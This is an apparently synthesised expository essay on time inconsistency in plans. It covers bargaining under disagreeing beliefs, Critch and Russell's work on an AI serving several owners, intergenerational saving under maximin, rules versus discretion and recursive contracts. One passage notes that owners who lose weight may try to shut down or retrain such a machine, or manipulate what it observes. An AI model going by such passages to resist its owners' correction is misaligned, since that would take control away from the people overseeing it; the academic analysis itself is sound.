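Suppose both litigants care only about expected money. If they settle after discovery, they avoid the trial and split the $25,000 they save. This gives the first litigant $827,500 if the news is good for her and $302,500 if it is bad, or $407,500 on average. If they settle before discovery, they save another $2,200. Splitting that as well gives her $407,600 and her opponent $592,400. Neither can reopen the settlement after seeing the evidence, because by then each has been paid and the claim is closed.

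Lippman and McCardle show that a litigant gets less from the embedded bargain if she is more risk-averse or impatient, and more if her opponent is. They also calculate what happens if one side can make take-it-or-leave-it offers. They assume the first litigant is much more risk-averse than her opponent, so she would accept about $112,000 before discovery, even though her expected share at trial is $405,000. If discovery then favoured her, she would have good reason to regret the settlement but could not undo it.

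In the coin toss, no such payment is available because neither party can hand over anything until the coin has fallen. The deal therefore works only if the loser keeps to it afterwards. Being able to bargain later does not change the deal itself. With (1.25, 1.25) as the disagreement point, the Nash bargain before the toss is still (2, 2).

### Parties who disagree about the odds

A and B agreed that the coin was fair. When people agree on probabilities in this way, a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi supports maximising a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's results do not extend well to people who form their own beliefs. It then matters whether a group respects its members' unanimous preferences *ex ante*, before the uncertainty is resolved, or only *ex post*, afterwards.

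Andrew Critch, a researcher on artificial intelligence, worked out what ex ante efficiency requires in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). Let wᵢ be party *i*'s initial weight and Pᵢ(o) the probability that it assigned in advance to the observation *o*. Each party judges a plan by its own beliefs, so its expected utility is

Eᵢ[Uᵢ] = Σₒ Pᵢ(o) Eᵢ[Uᵢ | o].

An efficient plan maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some pair of weights. Since the plan can specify a separate action for each observation, it should choose the action after *o* that maximises

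w₁P₁(o) E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o) E₂[U₂ | o].

Each party's weight is therefore multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened. If two parties start with equal weights, and one gave an event a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3, their weights are in the ratio 3 to 1 after the event. For a sequence of observations, Pᵢ is the probability that party i originally gave to the whole sequence, given the actions taken along the way. If the parties have the same beliefs, their relative weights do not change, and the result is Harsanyi's sum of utilities with fixed weights.

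The calculation resembles Bayes' rule for revising the probabilities of rival hypotheses. Critch's proof uses this resemblance by treating each party's initial weight as the probability that its entire view of the world, together with its utility function, is right. An efficient joint plan is then an optimal plan for a single planner who is unsure which party is right. But the weights measure influence over decisions, and a party that predicts successfully gains influence even over matters unrelated to the prediction.

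Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the result with a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If they agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting it. A planner who uses fixed weights and ignores the forecasts cannot give both of them an expected 27.

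The agreement amounts to a bet on the cake's colour. Suppose Alice gives a red cake a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it only 0.3. If the cake turns out red, Alice's weight is three times Bob's. Giving her the whole cake then scores 3 × 30 = 90, and splitting it scores 3 × 20 + 20 = 80, so she gets all of it. Bob gets a green cake, because he gave it a probability of 0.7 and Alice gave it only 0.1. By their own forecasts, the plan is worth 27 to Alice and 21 to Bob, so both prefer it to a split, which is worth 20 to each.

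Alice and Bob also each expect to gain influence. With equal initial weights, Alice will hold 75 per cent of the total weight if the cake is red and 12.5 per cent if it is green. She expects to hold 69 per cent on average by her own probabilities, and Bob also expects to hold 69 per cent by his.

If the cake turns out to be red, Alice gets all of it and Bob gets nothing. Even if Bob admits that his forecast was poor, he still likes cake as much as before, and a new bargain with equal weights would give him half. Critch and Russell suggest that making such bets explicit could help people reach agreement, but only if they remain willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. Weights that shift because parties discount at different rates raise a similar problem, but in that case the losing party can foresee its loss from the start.

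Bob also has a better argument for reopening this deal than B has after the coin toss. The early coin-toss deal raises the total expected payoff from 2.5 to 4, calculated with odds that both parties accept. The cake deal lowers the total from 40, which they would have got by splitting the cake, to 30. If the true probability of red is *q*, Alice's expected payoff is 30q and Bob's is 30(1 − q), so the total is 30 for any *q*. Both preferred the bet only because their forecasts were incompatible. Someone who thinks that a group should respect unanimous preferences only when they rest on shared beliefs would not consider the bet an improvement, even though it is efficient by Critch's definition.

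### A machine that acts for several people

Critch and Russell wanted to make shared AI systems attractive enough for people to choose over competing ones. Their examples range from a family's domestic robots to a powerful system that two nations might deploy together instead of racing to build their own. A machine that maximised a fixed weighted sum of its owners' utilities would miss agreements that all of them prefer. An efficient machine would have to evaluate each owner's interests using that owner's beliefs, updated on what the machine observes, and shift weight towards the owners whose beliefs better predicted those observations.

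The shift can become extreme over time. If Alice gives a probability of 0.55 to each of 50 successive observations and Bob gives each 0.5, weights that start equal end up at about 117 to 1 in Alice's favour. An owner who considered an observed event impossible permanently loses all influence. Owners can still choose a less extreme arrangement, but the theorem implies that, by their original beliefs, they could all have done better.

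The result applies to a policy that the owners choose once and that the machine then follows with a full memory of its observations and actions. It does not determine the initial weights, which the owners still have to negotiate. It also assumes that the owners know one another's beliefs and do not want to revise their own in response. This is demanding, because a well-informed partner's disagreement is often a good reason to reconsider, and a partner may have reasons to misstate its beliefs.

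Critch and Russell leave for later work the case in which owners keep some control after the machine starts operating. This case matters for time consistency because an owner who has lost weight may try to switch the machine off or have it retrained, and an owner who can influence what the machine observes may try to make their own forecasts come true. A machine that carries the original weights forward will keep to the agreement, but it cannot by itself stop its owners from replacing it with one that starts again from equal weights.

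## Plans made by one generation for the next

Plans for saving, public works or natural resources often outlast the people who make them, so people who never agreed to them have to carry them out. The philosopher John Rawls faced this problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their place in society. He argued that they would accept inequalities only if these help the worst-off, a rule that economists call *maximin*.

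Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, pointed out that maximin has an odd result when applied between generations, which is that it requires no saving. Saving makes every later generation richer and the first one poorer, and the first is already the worst off because nobody saved for it. If technology is improving anyway, maximin even requires the first generation to run down its capital. Population growth alone justifies some saving, just enough to keep capital per person constant. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year and capital is worth three years' output, that is 3 per cent of output.

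Rawls avoided this result by assuming that the people who choose the principles represent family lines and care about their descendants, which economists could model. Arrow objected that if the theory allows family feeling, there is no obvious reason to exclude national loyalty or envy. He also thought that a duty to save based on parental feeling would fall only on parents.

### The sawtooth path

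In *Rawls's principle of just saving*, first published in 1973, Arrow worked out what maximin requires when parents care about their children. Partha Dasgupta took up the same problem in *On some problems arising from Professor Rawls' conception of distributive justice* (1974). Suga and Udagawa (2007), in *Axiomatic Re-examination of the Maximin Principle in Arrow-Dasgupta Economy*, set out the model. Generation *t* inherits a stock kₜ and consumes cₜ of it, and each unit it leaves becomes γ units for the next generation. In the simplest version its welfare is

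Wₜ = U(cₜ) + αU(cₜ₊₁),

where α measures its concern for its children. Society chooses the path on which the lowest Wₜ is as high as possible. Arrow assumed that αγ is greater than 1, so that a parent whose child would consume the same amount as the parent prefers to leave a little more.

Suppose the first stock is 200, γ is 2, α is ⅔ and U is the logarithm. If every generation consumes 100, the stock stays at 200 and everyone's welfare is 7.675. Generation 0 can do better by consuming less, as long as its children consume the extra. Arrow proved that the maximin path repeats a cycle, here of two generations. Each cycle maximises ln c₀ + ⅔ ln c₁ while returning the stock to 200, which requires c₀ + c₁/2 = 150. Consumption therefore alternates between 90 and 120. The generations that consume 90 have a welfare of 7.691 and the others have 7.787, so all of them are better off than with a constant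 100.

But generation 1 inherits 220, and if society applies maximin again, it treats generation 1 as the first generation. The new consumption path is 99, 132, 99, 132. Every generation from 1 onward gains, because the lowest welfare among them is now 7.850, which is higher than any generation's welfare under the old plan. Generation 0 gave up 10 units so that its children could consume 120, but they consume only 99. Its welfare falls to 7.563, which is lower than if nobody had saved.

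The two generations disagree because generation 0 cares about its children but not about its grandchildren, who are generation 1's children. Under the old plan, generation 1 has 120 units and its children have only 90. Generation 1 could give up one unit to provide its children with two, and it would like to do so.

Arrow doubted that the sawtooth path matched any intuitive idea of justice. But Suga and Udagawa derive the same path from a weak efficiency condition and an axiom that favours the worse-off of two groups of successive generations, so its unevenness does not come from indifference to equality.

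Dasgupta also considered what the generations would do if each looked after its own welfare. In this approach, as Simmons (1975) describes it in *Intertemporal Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, each generation chooses its saving rate and takes the next one's rate as given. In the example, each generation passes on 40 per cent of its stock whatever its children do, and consumption falls from 120 to 96 to 77. No generation wants to depart from this path, so it is consistent, but Simmons warned that such paths may be inefficient, and this one is. If generation 0 left one more unit and generation 1 consumed the resulting two, both would gain and nobody else would lose. But generation 1 would pass on 40 per cent of those two units, so generation 0 does not leave the extra one.

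### Caring about all one's descendants

Guillermo Calvo argued in 1978 that Arrow and Dasgupta had modelled family feeling in the wrong way. In his version, which HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* explains, parents care about their children's whole welfare, including the children's concern for their own children:

Vₜ = U(cₜ) + αVₜ₊₁ = U(cₜ) + αU(cₜ₊₁) + α²U(cₜ₊₂) + …

Society now maximises the smallest Vₜ. Calvo proved that this can give a consistent plan in the standard growth model, where extra capital brings diminishing returns.

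When capital is scarce, a unit saved yields more than 1/α units, and a generation that cares about its whole line wants to save. Consumption then rises over time, so the first generation is the worst off, and maximising the lowest welfare means maximising its welfare, V₀. When generation 1 chooses, it is the worst off of those that remain, so the rule maximises its welfare in turn. Because V₀ is a discounted sum with a constant factor, the rest of the original path is still optimal.

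When capital is so plentiful that a unit saved yields less than 1/α, the first generation would like to run the stock down. This would leave its descendants worse off than itself, which maximin rules out. The best path therefore keeps the stock constant and gives every generation the same welfare. The next generation, generation 1, inherits the same stock and so chooses the same path.

In the numerical example, a saved unit always yields 2, which is more than 1/α = 1.5, so the first case applies. Each generation consumes a third of its stock.

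| Consumption of generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No net saving | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sawtooth plan | 90 | 120 | 90 | 120 |
| Maximin applied afresh by every generation | 90 | 99 | 109 | 120 |
| Each generation looks after its own welfare | 120 | 96 | 77 | 61 |
| Calvo's version | 67 | 89 | 119 | 158 |

Calvo's version makes the plan consistent but leaves the first generation much poorer. Generation 0 consumes 67 when it could have had 100, and this counts as helping the worst-off under the rule because generation 0 takes so much satisfaction in its descendants' prosperity. Someone who thinks justice concerns people's own living standards will find this no better than the sawtooth.

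The result also depends on the available paths. Suppose α is ½ and society can choose between two streams of utility. The first gives 0 to generation 0 and 4 to every later generation. The second gives 0 to generation 0, 7 to generation 1 and 3 to every later generation. Generation 0 is the worst off under both streams, with welfare of 4 under the first and 5 under the second, so society chooses the second. Once generation 0 has gone, the lowest welfare is 8 under the first stream and 6 under the second, so society switches to the first.

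Several economists looked for the boundary between the consistent and inconsistent cases. Rodriguez (1981), in *Rawls' Maximin Criterion and Time Consistency*, published a generalisation, and Grout (1982), in *Time Inconsistency and the Use of the Maximin Principle*, examined maximin as a criterion for just saving. Leininger (1985), in *Rawls' Maximin Criterion and Time-Consistency*, gave a complete solution for societies with a nonlinear technology and preferences that conflict over time. Consistency and optimality are compatible in only some of these societies. Leininger also extended the consistent case to a very wide class of models, showing that an earlier result was partly wrong.

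A recent alternative keeps some of maximin's concern for the worse-off and is always consistent. Mononen (2024), in *Dynamically Consistent Intergenerational Welfare*, asks which rules for ranking streams of utility will survive when no generation can bind the next. He requires a rule to approve of any change that helps some generation and harms none, and to use a common scale for everyone's utility. If the rule must also treat the passage of time in the same way at every date, one of the two possible forms is

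V(x₀, x₁, …) = min [(1 − δ)x₀ + δV(x₁, x₂, …)],

where the minimum is over discount factors δ between two fixed limits. With limits of 0.4 and 0.8, a stream of 10 followed by 5 for ever is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6, and a stream of 5 followed by 10 for ever is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. The rule puts more weight on whichever is lower, the present generation's utility or the value of the future. As the limits approach 0 and 1, it approaches maximin. Short of that extreme, the value always rises with the value of the continuation, which is Bellman's condition. The other form takes the maximum and favours the better-off.

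### A saving game between generations

Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, studied how much successive generations would save without a planner. Each generation discounts quasi-hyperbolically, giving itself and its successors the weights 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. When β is below 1, its altruism is imperfect, since it favours itself over its children by more than it favours its children over its grandchildren. The generations are in the same position as the successive selves of a sophisticated planner.

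The equilibrium is easy to find with logarithmic utility. Suppose each later generation passes on a fixed share of its stock. All future consumption is then proportional to what the present generation leaves, and the future weights add up to βδ/(1 − δ). A generation that passes on a share *s* therefore maximises

ln(1 − s) + [βδ/(1 − δ)] ln s,

which gives s = βδ/(1 − δ + βδ). With β = ½ and δ = 0.8, each generation passes on two-thirds of its stock.

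If a generation could instead choose one saving share for itself and everyone after it, a higher share would compound, because the capital stock three generations ahead would have passed through three rounds of saving. The generation would maximise 3 ln(1 − s) + 10 ln s, which gives a best share of 10/13, or 77 per cent. Judged by its own weights, the first generation would gain from this change. Later generations would gain by the same amount and also inherit more capital. If each unit passed on becomes 1.5 units, the stock is constant in equilibrium and grows by 15 per cent a generation at the higher share.

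The higher rate of 77 per cent does not last without enforcement, because a generation does best by passing on two-thirds even if it expects its successors to pass on 77 per cent. The first generation would most like to pass on two-thirds itself and bind every later generation to 80 per cent. Its children would be better off under that arrangement than in equilibrium, but they would prefer to have the same exemption from the 80 per cent rate.

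The direction of the time inconsistency can change when generations overlap. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2014), in *Second-best national saving and growth with intergenerational disagreement*, study governments that maximise a weighted sum of the welfare of the young and old now alive. Parents care fully about their children, and children care nothing for their parents. If parents discount each further generation by 0.8 and the government gives young and old equal weight, it gives a weight of 1 to the consumption of today's old, 1.8 to that of the next period's old, and 1.44 to that of the old in the period after. The consumption of today's old gets less weight because only they care about it, while everyone alive cares about future consumption.

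Such a government is biased against the present. It expects its successors to share this bias and save more than it would like, so it has reason to support institutions that limit their saving. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that binding later governments can then lower growth and harm the generations it was supposed to protect. If parents also undervalue future generations, the two biases counteract each other, and the outcome depends on which is stronger.

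### An oil deposit and its successive owners

Millner and Heal contrast Ada and Bertha, who both live through the whole plan, with a nation that discovers enough oil to last for generations. The nation spends the oil income on public goods that benefit all citizens equally. Some citizens are Avaricious and discount later generations heavily, and others are Benevolent and discount them lightly. In each period, the citizens then alive decide how much oil to extract.

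Suppose the two types are equally numerous, with discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9 per generation, and that 1,000 barrels must last for three generations with logarithmic utility. The average weights on the three generations are 1, 0.65 and 0.485, so the first electorate plans for them to use 468, 304 and 227 barrels. The second electorate has 532 barrels left and the same mix of opinions. It gives itself a weight of 1 and the third generation 0.65, so it uses 322 barrels instead of the planned 304 and leaves 209 for the third generation.

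To carry out the first electorate's plan, the second would have to weight the Avaricious and the Benevolent in the ratio 4 to 9. Among people who made the plan together, that shift compensates the patient for an earlier concession. But the Avaricious citizens of the second generation received nothing in the first, and they have half the votes. Millner and Heal therefore find it plausible that, if the mix of opinions stays stable, each electorate will apply the same weights as the last, which makes the sequence time-invariant and therefore inconsistent.

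Millner and Heal construct a welfare function as an ethical standard. It adds up the lifetime utility of everyone ever born, discounting each person's utility from birth at that person's own rate and then multiplying it by their own ethical weight. These weights never change, so the plan that is best now remains best later. The function ignores citizens' opinions about how much future generations matter, so voters who used it would have to set those opinions aside, which is a lot to ask.

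### Discounting from birth

Whether the planner keeps to its plan can depend on the date from which it discounts each person's utility. Suppose Ruth is born in period 0 and Sam in period 1. Each lives for two periods and values old age half as much as youth, and the planner gives each generation 0.8 times the weight of the one before. In period 0, the planner gives Ruth's old age a weight of 0.5 and Sam's youth a weight of 0.8. With logarithmic utility, it therefore plans to give Ruth 38 per cent of what the two consume in period 1. If the planner discounts Ruth's remaining utility from period 1 when that period arrives, her weight rises to 1 while Sam's is 0.8, and her share rises to 56 per cent. If it still discounts from her birth, the weights remain 0.5 and 0.8, and her share stays at 38 per cent.

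In *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Uncertain Lifetimes*, Calvo and Obstfeld (1985) study an economy in which people are born continuously and may die at any age. They prove that a planner who discounts the utility of the unborn to their dates of birth, and that of the living to the present, will revise the plan once the unborn have arrived. A planner who treats everyone now alive as newborn will generally revise the plan too. An earlier criterion of Paul Samuelson's counted only people born from the planning date onward, so a planner who reapplied it each period would leave the old with nothing, whatever the previous plan had promised them. Samuelson prevented this by requiring the planner to take the old people's consumption as given.

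Calvo and Obstfeld (1988) show that, for one utilitarian criterion, the planner can solve the problem in two steps. The planner first decides how much society should consume in total at each date, as in a standard growth problem, and then divides that amount among the people alive. A government can reach the same result in a market economy, without issuing debt, if it has a wide enough range of lump-sum taxes and transfers. In the 1985 version, they add that these taxes and transfers generally have to depend on age.

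Consistency can disadvantage the old. If people discount at a rate θ and the planner discounts generations at a rate ρ, a person aged *a* has a weight of e^((ρ−θ)a) relative to a newborn. When the two rates are equal, everyone alive consumes the same amount. But if the planner treats all generations equally (ρ = 0) and people discount at 2 per cent a year, an 80-year-old counts for only a fifth as much as a newborn. The 80-year-old could fairly object that her present needs matter as much to her as other people's do to them, and that she discounted her old age when it was still in the future.

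### Whether an earlier generation may bind a later one

One reason to allow binding, in the oil deposit example, is that it protects the third generation from the second. The third generation has no vote in either of the first two decisions, and it receives 227 barrels if the first plan holds and 209 if it does not. The case for binding is stronger in Phelps and Pollak's game, where a binding rate of 77 per cent benefits every generation, including those that are bound. An earlier generation may also have made a sacrifice for the plan. On the sawtooth path, for example, generation 0 gives up 10 units and ends up worse off than if it had saved nothing.

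But the later generation never agreed to anything, and it is hard to see how a sacrifice it did not ask for could oblige it. On the sawtooth path, everyone from generation 1 onward is better off when the plan is dropped. Generation 0 objects that its children saved for their own children when it wanted them to spend, but parents do not usually have a right to decide that. The first electorate's oil plan has no special authority either. Its 227 barrels reflect the opinions of the citizens alive at the time, and a more Avaricious electorate would have bound its successors to something worse. Gonzalez and colleagues show how a generation with the power to bind later ones may use it to hold them back.

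These objections are strongest when the generation making the plan serves its own tastes, and much weaker when the generation bound by the plan would also want its successors to follow it. Rawls's own test comes close to the second case. According to Simmons, people taking the test consider what they would save in each generation they might belong to, if all the others saved at the same rate. Brendon and Ellison apply a similar idea to economic policy by having it chosen without knowledge of when it will take effect.

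Simmons proposed a rule that gives earlier generations duties toward later ones but very little control over them. Each generation may change the mix of assets but must leave its successors able to produce as much as it could itself. The rule is consistent because every generation faces the same requirement, although the first can still gain an advantage. Suppose output is the square root of the product of two kinds of capital, and the first generation inherits 160 units of one and 40 of the other. It can produce 80, but 80 units of each would produce the same amount. The first generation therefore switches to the even mix and consumes its output of 80 plus the 40 units of capital it no longer needs, for a total of 120. Every later generation consumes 80. The rule also cannot stop a generation from leaving too little, because the people it wrongs arrive too late to bargain with it.

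## Binding commitment and plans that carry past promises forward

A planner may need to bind itself even if it discounts at a constant rate, cares only about the public's welfare and never changes its aims. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, traced this need to people basing today's decisions partly on the policy they expect tomorrow. Once they have acted, the planner can no longer influence those decisions, and a different policy may then look better.

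One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose that building houses there instead of elsewhere is worth 3 to the residents, a levee costs the government 8, and floods would do 12 in damage to unprotected houses. The best outcome is no houses and no levee. But once the houses are built, the levee is worth its cost. People expect this and build, and society ends up 5 worse off. Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everyone use it freely, but inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent.

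Bellman's argument fails here because it assumes that the first planner could have scheduled any later policy after the same first step. A government that planned to build the levee could not have kept people off the flood plain.

Kydland and Prescott prove the general point with two periods. Let p₁ and p₂ be the policies, x₁ and x₂ people's decisions, and S(x₁, x₂, p₁, p₂) social welfare. People choose x₁ = X₁(p₁, p₂) and x₂ = X₂(x₁, p₁, p₂), so the first decision depends on the second policy. In period two, the planner takes x₁ as given and sets

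∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂p₂) = 0.

A planner who chooses both policies at the start has an extra term on the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂p₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

This is the effect that expecting p₂ has on welfare through people's first decision. Unless it is zero, the two planners choose different policies. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the result holds even when all households are identical, so conflict of interest cannot explain it.

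### The gain from surprise inflation

In Kydland and Prescott's main example, unemployment falls below its natural rate only if inflation is higher than people expected. A simple quadratic version shows what commitment is worth. Let π be inflation, πᵉ expected inflation, and *k* the surprise that would bring employment to its ideal level. The government wants to minimise

π² + (π − πᵉ − k)².

If a binding rule fixes inflation, people expect that rate, so the loss is π² + k². The best rule is therefore zero inflation, with a loss of k². But once people expect zero, the government can reduce its loss to k²/2 by setting inflation at k/2. People who understand this will not expect zero. For any πᵉ, the government's best response is (πᵉ + k)/2, which matches what people expected only when both equal k. Without commitment, inflation is therefore k and the loss is 2k², twice as much as under the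 rule, with no gain in employment.

A government that foresees all this still cannot avoid it. Kydland and Prescott call the policy a sophisticated planner would follow "consistent", and they argue that it can be worse than a rule.

Kydland and Prescott also simulated a tax credit for investment. In each round, the government chose the best policy assuming firms would keep investing as before, and the firms then adjusted to the new policy. The rounds usually settled on a consistent policy, but Kydland and Prescott could always find a simple rule that did better. In one case, the first two revisions helped, but the final policy was worse than never varying the credit. In another, investment and output swung more widely with every round. They chose plausible numbers for the model but did not test it against past policy.

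### Making promises part of the state

A later planner can optimise afresh and still carry out the original plan if the state includes what people were led to expect. One way to do this is to record *promised utility*, the total payoff that a party is due from a given date onward. Suppose a plan owes A a total of *w*, and let P(w) be the most that B can then receive. With a discount factor of δ,

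P(w) = max [u_B + δP(w′)], subject to u_A + δw′ = w,

where u_A and u_B are current payoffs and w′ is A's promised utility from the next date. The next planner must deliver w′, and the rest of the plan is the best way to do so.

*Recursive Contracts and Endogenously Incomplete Markets* (Golosov, Tsyvinski and Werquin, 2016) uses this method to study insurance for people whose needs nobody else can observe. In the best plan, someone who reports a high need consumes more now but is promised less utility later, because otherwise everyone would report a high need.

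Marcet and Marimon (2019), in *Recursive Contracts*, record promises as Pareto weights instead. Suppose party *i* can leave at date *t* and obtain a payoff of dᵢ(t). The planner maximises a weighted sum of the parties' discounted utilities, with initial weights αᵢ, while making sure at every date that

uᵢ(t) + δuᵢ(t+1) + δ²uᵢ(t+2) + … ≥ dᵢ(t).

Ordinary dynamic programming cannot handle this constraint, because what is allowed today depends on what the planner will do later. Marcet and Marimon give the constraint a multiplier, δᵗγᵢ(t), which measures how much the planner would gain if the constraint were slightly looser. The multiplier is zero if the party has no wish to leave.

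The next step is to collect every term that contains uᵢ(t). The objective contributes δᵗαᵢuᵢ(t). Each constraint from an earlier date *s* also includes uᵢ(t), discounted by δᵗ⁻ˢ, so it contributes δˢγᵢ(s) × δᵗ⁻ˢ = δᵗγᵢ(s) times uᵢ(t). The constraint at date *t* contributes δᵗγᵢ(t) in the same way. The total weight on uᵢ(t) is therefore δᵗμᵢ(t), where

μᵢ(t) = αᵢ + γᵢ(0) + γᵢ(1) + … + γᵢ(t) = μᵢ(t−1) + γᵢ(t).

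Each party's weight is a running total that rises whenever the planner has to stop it from leaving. If *x* is the physical state and μ the list of inherited weights, the problem has the recursive form

W(x, μ) = min over γ ≥ 0, max over actions, of Σᵢ[(μᵢ + γᵢ)uᵢ − γᵢdᵢ] + δW(x′, μ + γ).

The planner's problem is to maximise this expression over actions and minimise it over the multipliers, which penalises any action that breaks a constraint. A planner who inherits the weights μ will carry out the rest of the plan, but one who goes back to the initial weights α generally will not. Weights also shift when parties have different discount factors, but here they shift even if everyone is equally patient.

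Some constraints involve expectations only one period ahead, as when people decide how much to save by predicting next year's tax. The planner then needs to remember only the latest multiplier. In a 2009 draft of their paper, Marcet and Marimon describe the usual time-inconsistency problem as setting this multiplier to zero when it should be positive.

The two methods are closely related, because the ratio of the weights measures how much B must give up for A to receive slightly more. Using weights avoids a difficulty with promised utility, which requires the planner to know which promises it can keep. But Cole and Kubler (2011), in *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets*, note that weights can be ambiguous, because a single pair fits many different promises where the frontier of feasible payoffs is straight. Their solution is to hold a lottery between the two ends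 of the straight section and include its result in the state.

### Sharing risk when anyone can leave

An example with two farming households shows how the weights work. Together, A and B harvest 20 units a year. In any year, it is equally likely that A harvests 15 and B 5, that both harvest 10, or that A harvests 5 and B 15. They cannot store food, each household's utility is the logarithm of its consumption, and their discount factor is 0.75. A household that leaves the arrangement must live on its own harvests from then on.

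If the two households could commit, they would each consume 10 every year. But a household that has just harvested 15 would rather leave than give up 5. Suppose they start with equal weights of 1 and A has the first good harvest. The planner has to raise A's weight to 1.23, so that A consumes 11 and gives B 4. If both harvest 10 the following year, the weights do not change and A again consumes 11. B is in effect repaying part of the earlier help. When B eventually harvests 15, its weight rises to 1.52 and the shares reverse.

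After A's good year, A's expected future is worth as much to it as consuming 10.06 units every year, and B's is worth as much to it as 9.83. Living alone would be worth 9.09. A planner who restored equal weights every year would cancel B's repayment, since each household would consume 10 whenever both harvested 10. Knowing this, a household with 15 would give up at most 3.5, so the other would get less when it needed help most.

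Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, found this pattern in agreements between a firm and a worker, either of whom can leave and trade at a fluctuating market wage. At each market wage, a range of contract wages keeps both sides in the agreement. The contract wage stays the same while it is within the current range, and otherwise moves only to the nearest end. Thomas and Worrall (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts Redux*, return to the model and connect it with later work on agreements in which effort is costly but observable.

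How much risk the parties can share depends heavily on their patience. In the farming example, equal shares would last if the discount factor were above about 0.81. More generally, *Implications of efficient risk sharing without commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) shows that efficient arrangements lead to full risk-sharing in the long run if people are patient enough, while less patient people always share risk imperfectly. Imperfect sharing may therefore be the best the parties can do without commitment. Kocherlakota also shows that the way past events affect consumption can help distinguish a lack of commitment from other causes of imperfect sharing, such as private information.

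Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, tested the theory with data from three Indian villages. They set each household's initial weight from its consumption in the first period, then used actual incomes and the updating rule to predict later consumption. Their model did better than both a full-insurance model and one in which transfers depend only on current conditions. It fully explained how consumption responded to income, but predicted that wealthier households would consume more than they did.

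Other explanations may fit better elsewhere. Golosov and colleagues report that Cynthia Kinnan concluded hidden income was the more likely obstacle to insurance in Thai villages. They also report that Melanie Morten's research in India suggests the chance to migrate for work makes leaving more attractive and so reduces risk-sharing. Bold, in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing*, questions the assumption that households leave one at a time. If a whole village can organise insurance, a smaller group of households can presumably leave together and insure one another, which further limits how much risk the village can share.

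### Which date's plan to keep

Commitment usually favours the date at which it begins. The first planner inherits no multipliers, so it can exploit existing expectations while promising that later planners will not. *Dynamic Rawlsian Policy* (Brendon and Ellison, 2012) quotes Lars Svensson's question, "Why is period 0 special?", and compares several answers in a model of monetary policy.

In their model, inflation depends on current output and on the inflation that people expect next period. Suppose that

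π(t) = 0.9π(t+1) + 0.2y(t),

where *y* is output relative to its level under permanent zero inflation. Each period's loss is π² + 0.2(y − 3)², and policymakers discount future losses by 0.9 a period. The table shows the results of four policies, with total losses counted from the policymaker's own date onward.

| Policy | Inflation | Output | Loss to the first policymaker | Loss to a policymaker in the distant future |
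|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 2 | 1 | 48 | 48 |
| Commitment from the first date | 1, 0.67, 0.44, … | 2, 1.33, 0.89, … | 15 | 18 |
| Timeless perspective | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Date hidden behind a veil | 0.29 | 0.14 | 17.1 | 17.1 |

The first policymaker would choose the second policy. It allows some inflation at the start and promises less later, and the promise itself raises output because people expect inflation to fall. Later policymakers have to keep the promise after most of its benefits are over.

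Michael Woodford's *timeless perspective* removes the first date's advantage by having every policymaker, including the first, follow the plan that someone would have made in the infinitely distant past. In practice, the first policymaker starts with the multiplier at its long-run value instead of zero, so inflation in this model is zero from the outset. Brendon and Ellison object that this imposes the preferences of a policymaker who never existed. They also point out that the method may not be well defined when constraints depend on the whole future, as they do when parties can leave.

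Their alternative is to choose policy without knowing the date at which it will apply, behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance. The planner cannot treat the first date differently from any other. In a model like this one, with no random shocks and no capital or other stocks, the planner therefore chooses the best constant levels of inflation and output. Every policymaker prefers the result to the timeless policy. The loss in each period is 1.71 instead of 1.80. (The formula that Brendon and Ellison print for this loss would give a much smaller figure, but 1.71 follows from their solutions for inflation and output.)

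Policymakers do not all agree on the veil policy, since the first still prefers its own plan, which has a loss of 15. Counting the first date as 0, policymakers from date 5 onward prefer the veil policy to what remains of that plan. The argument for the veil is that no policymaker has a better claim than any other to exploit expectations. A practical argument against the first policymaker's plan is that a government that allows itself one exception gives people a reason to expect another.

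Choosing a fair plan does not make it binding. If people expected the veil policy to continue, a policymaker could raise inflation to 0.71 for one period and cut that period's loss from 1.71 to 0.61. Capital complicates the problem further, because a planner could work out the date from the size of the capital stock. Brendon and Ellison therefore have the planner choose such stocks separately from the variables that shape expectations.

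### The cost of being bound

A committed planner can still respond to events if the plan specifies what to do in each case. Kydland and Prescott note that their argument applies equally to such plans. Flexibility is harder to preserve when nobody foresaw an event, or when only the later planner can tell whether it has happened.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos examined the second case in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006). Suppose a household has 100 units to spend over this year and next. Last year it cared equally about both years, but now it gives next year half as much weight as this year. This year's needs may be ordinary or high, with equal probability, and only the household will know which has occurred. High needs triple the weight on this year's spending. The household values each year's spending by its logarithm. The table compares the expected losses, under last year's weights,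 from different ways the household could have bound itself last year.

| Arrangement | Spending this year, ordinary needs | Spending this year, high needs | Expected loss relative to the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 50 | 75 | 0 |
| Free choice | 66.7 | 85.7 | 0.138 |
| Fixed amount | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0.092 |
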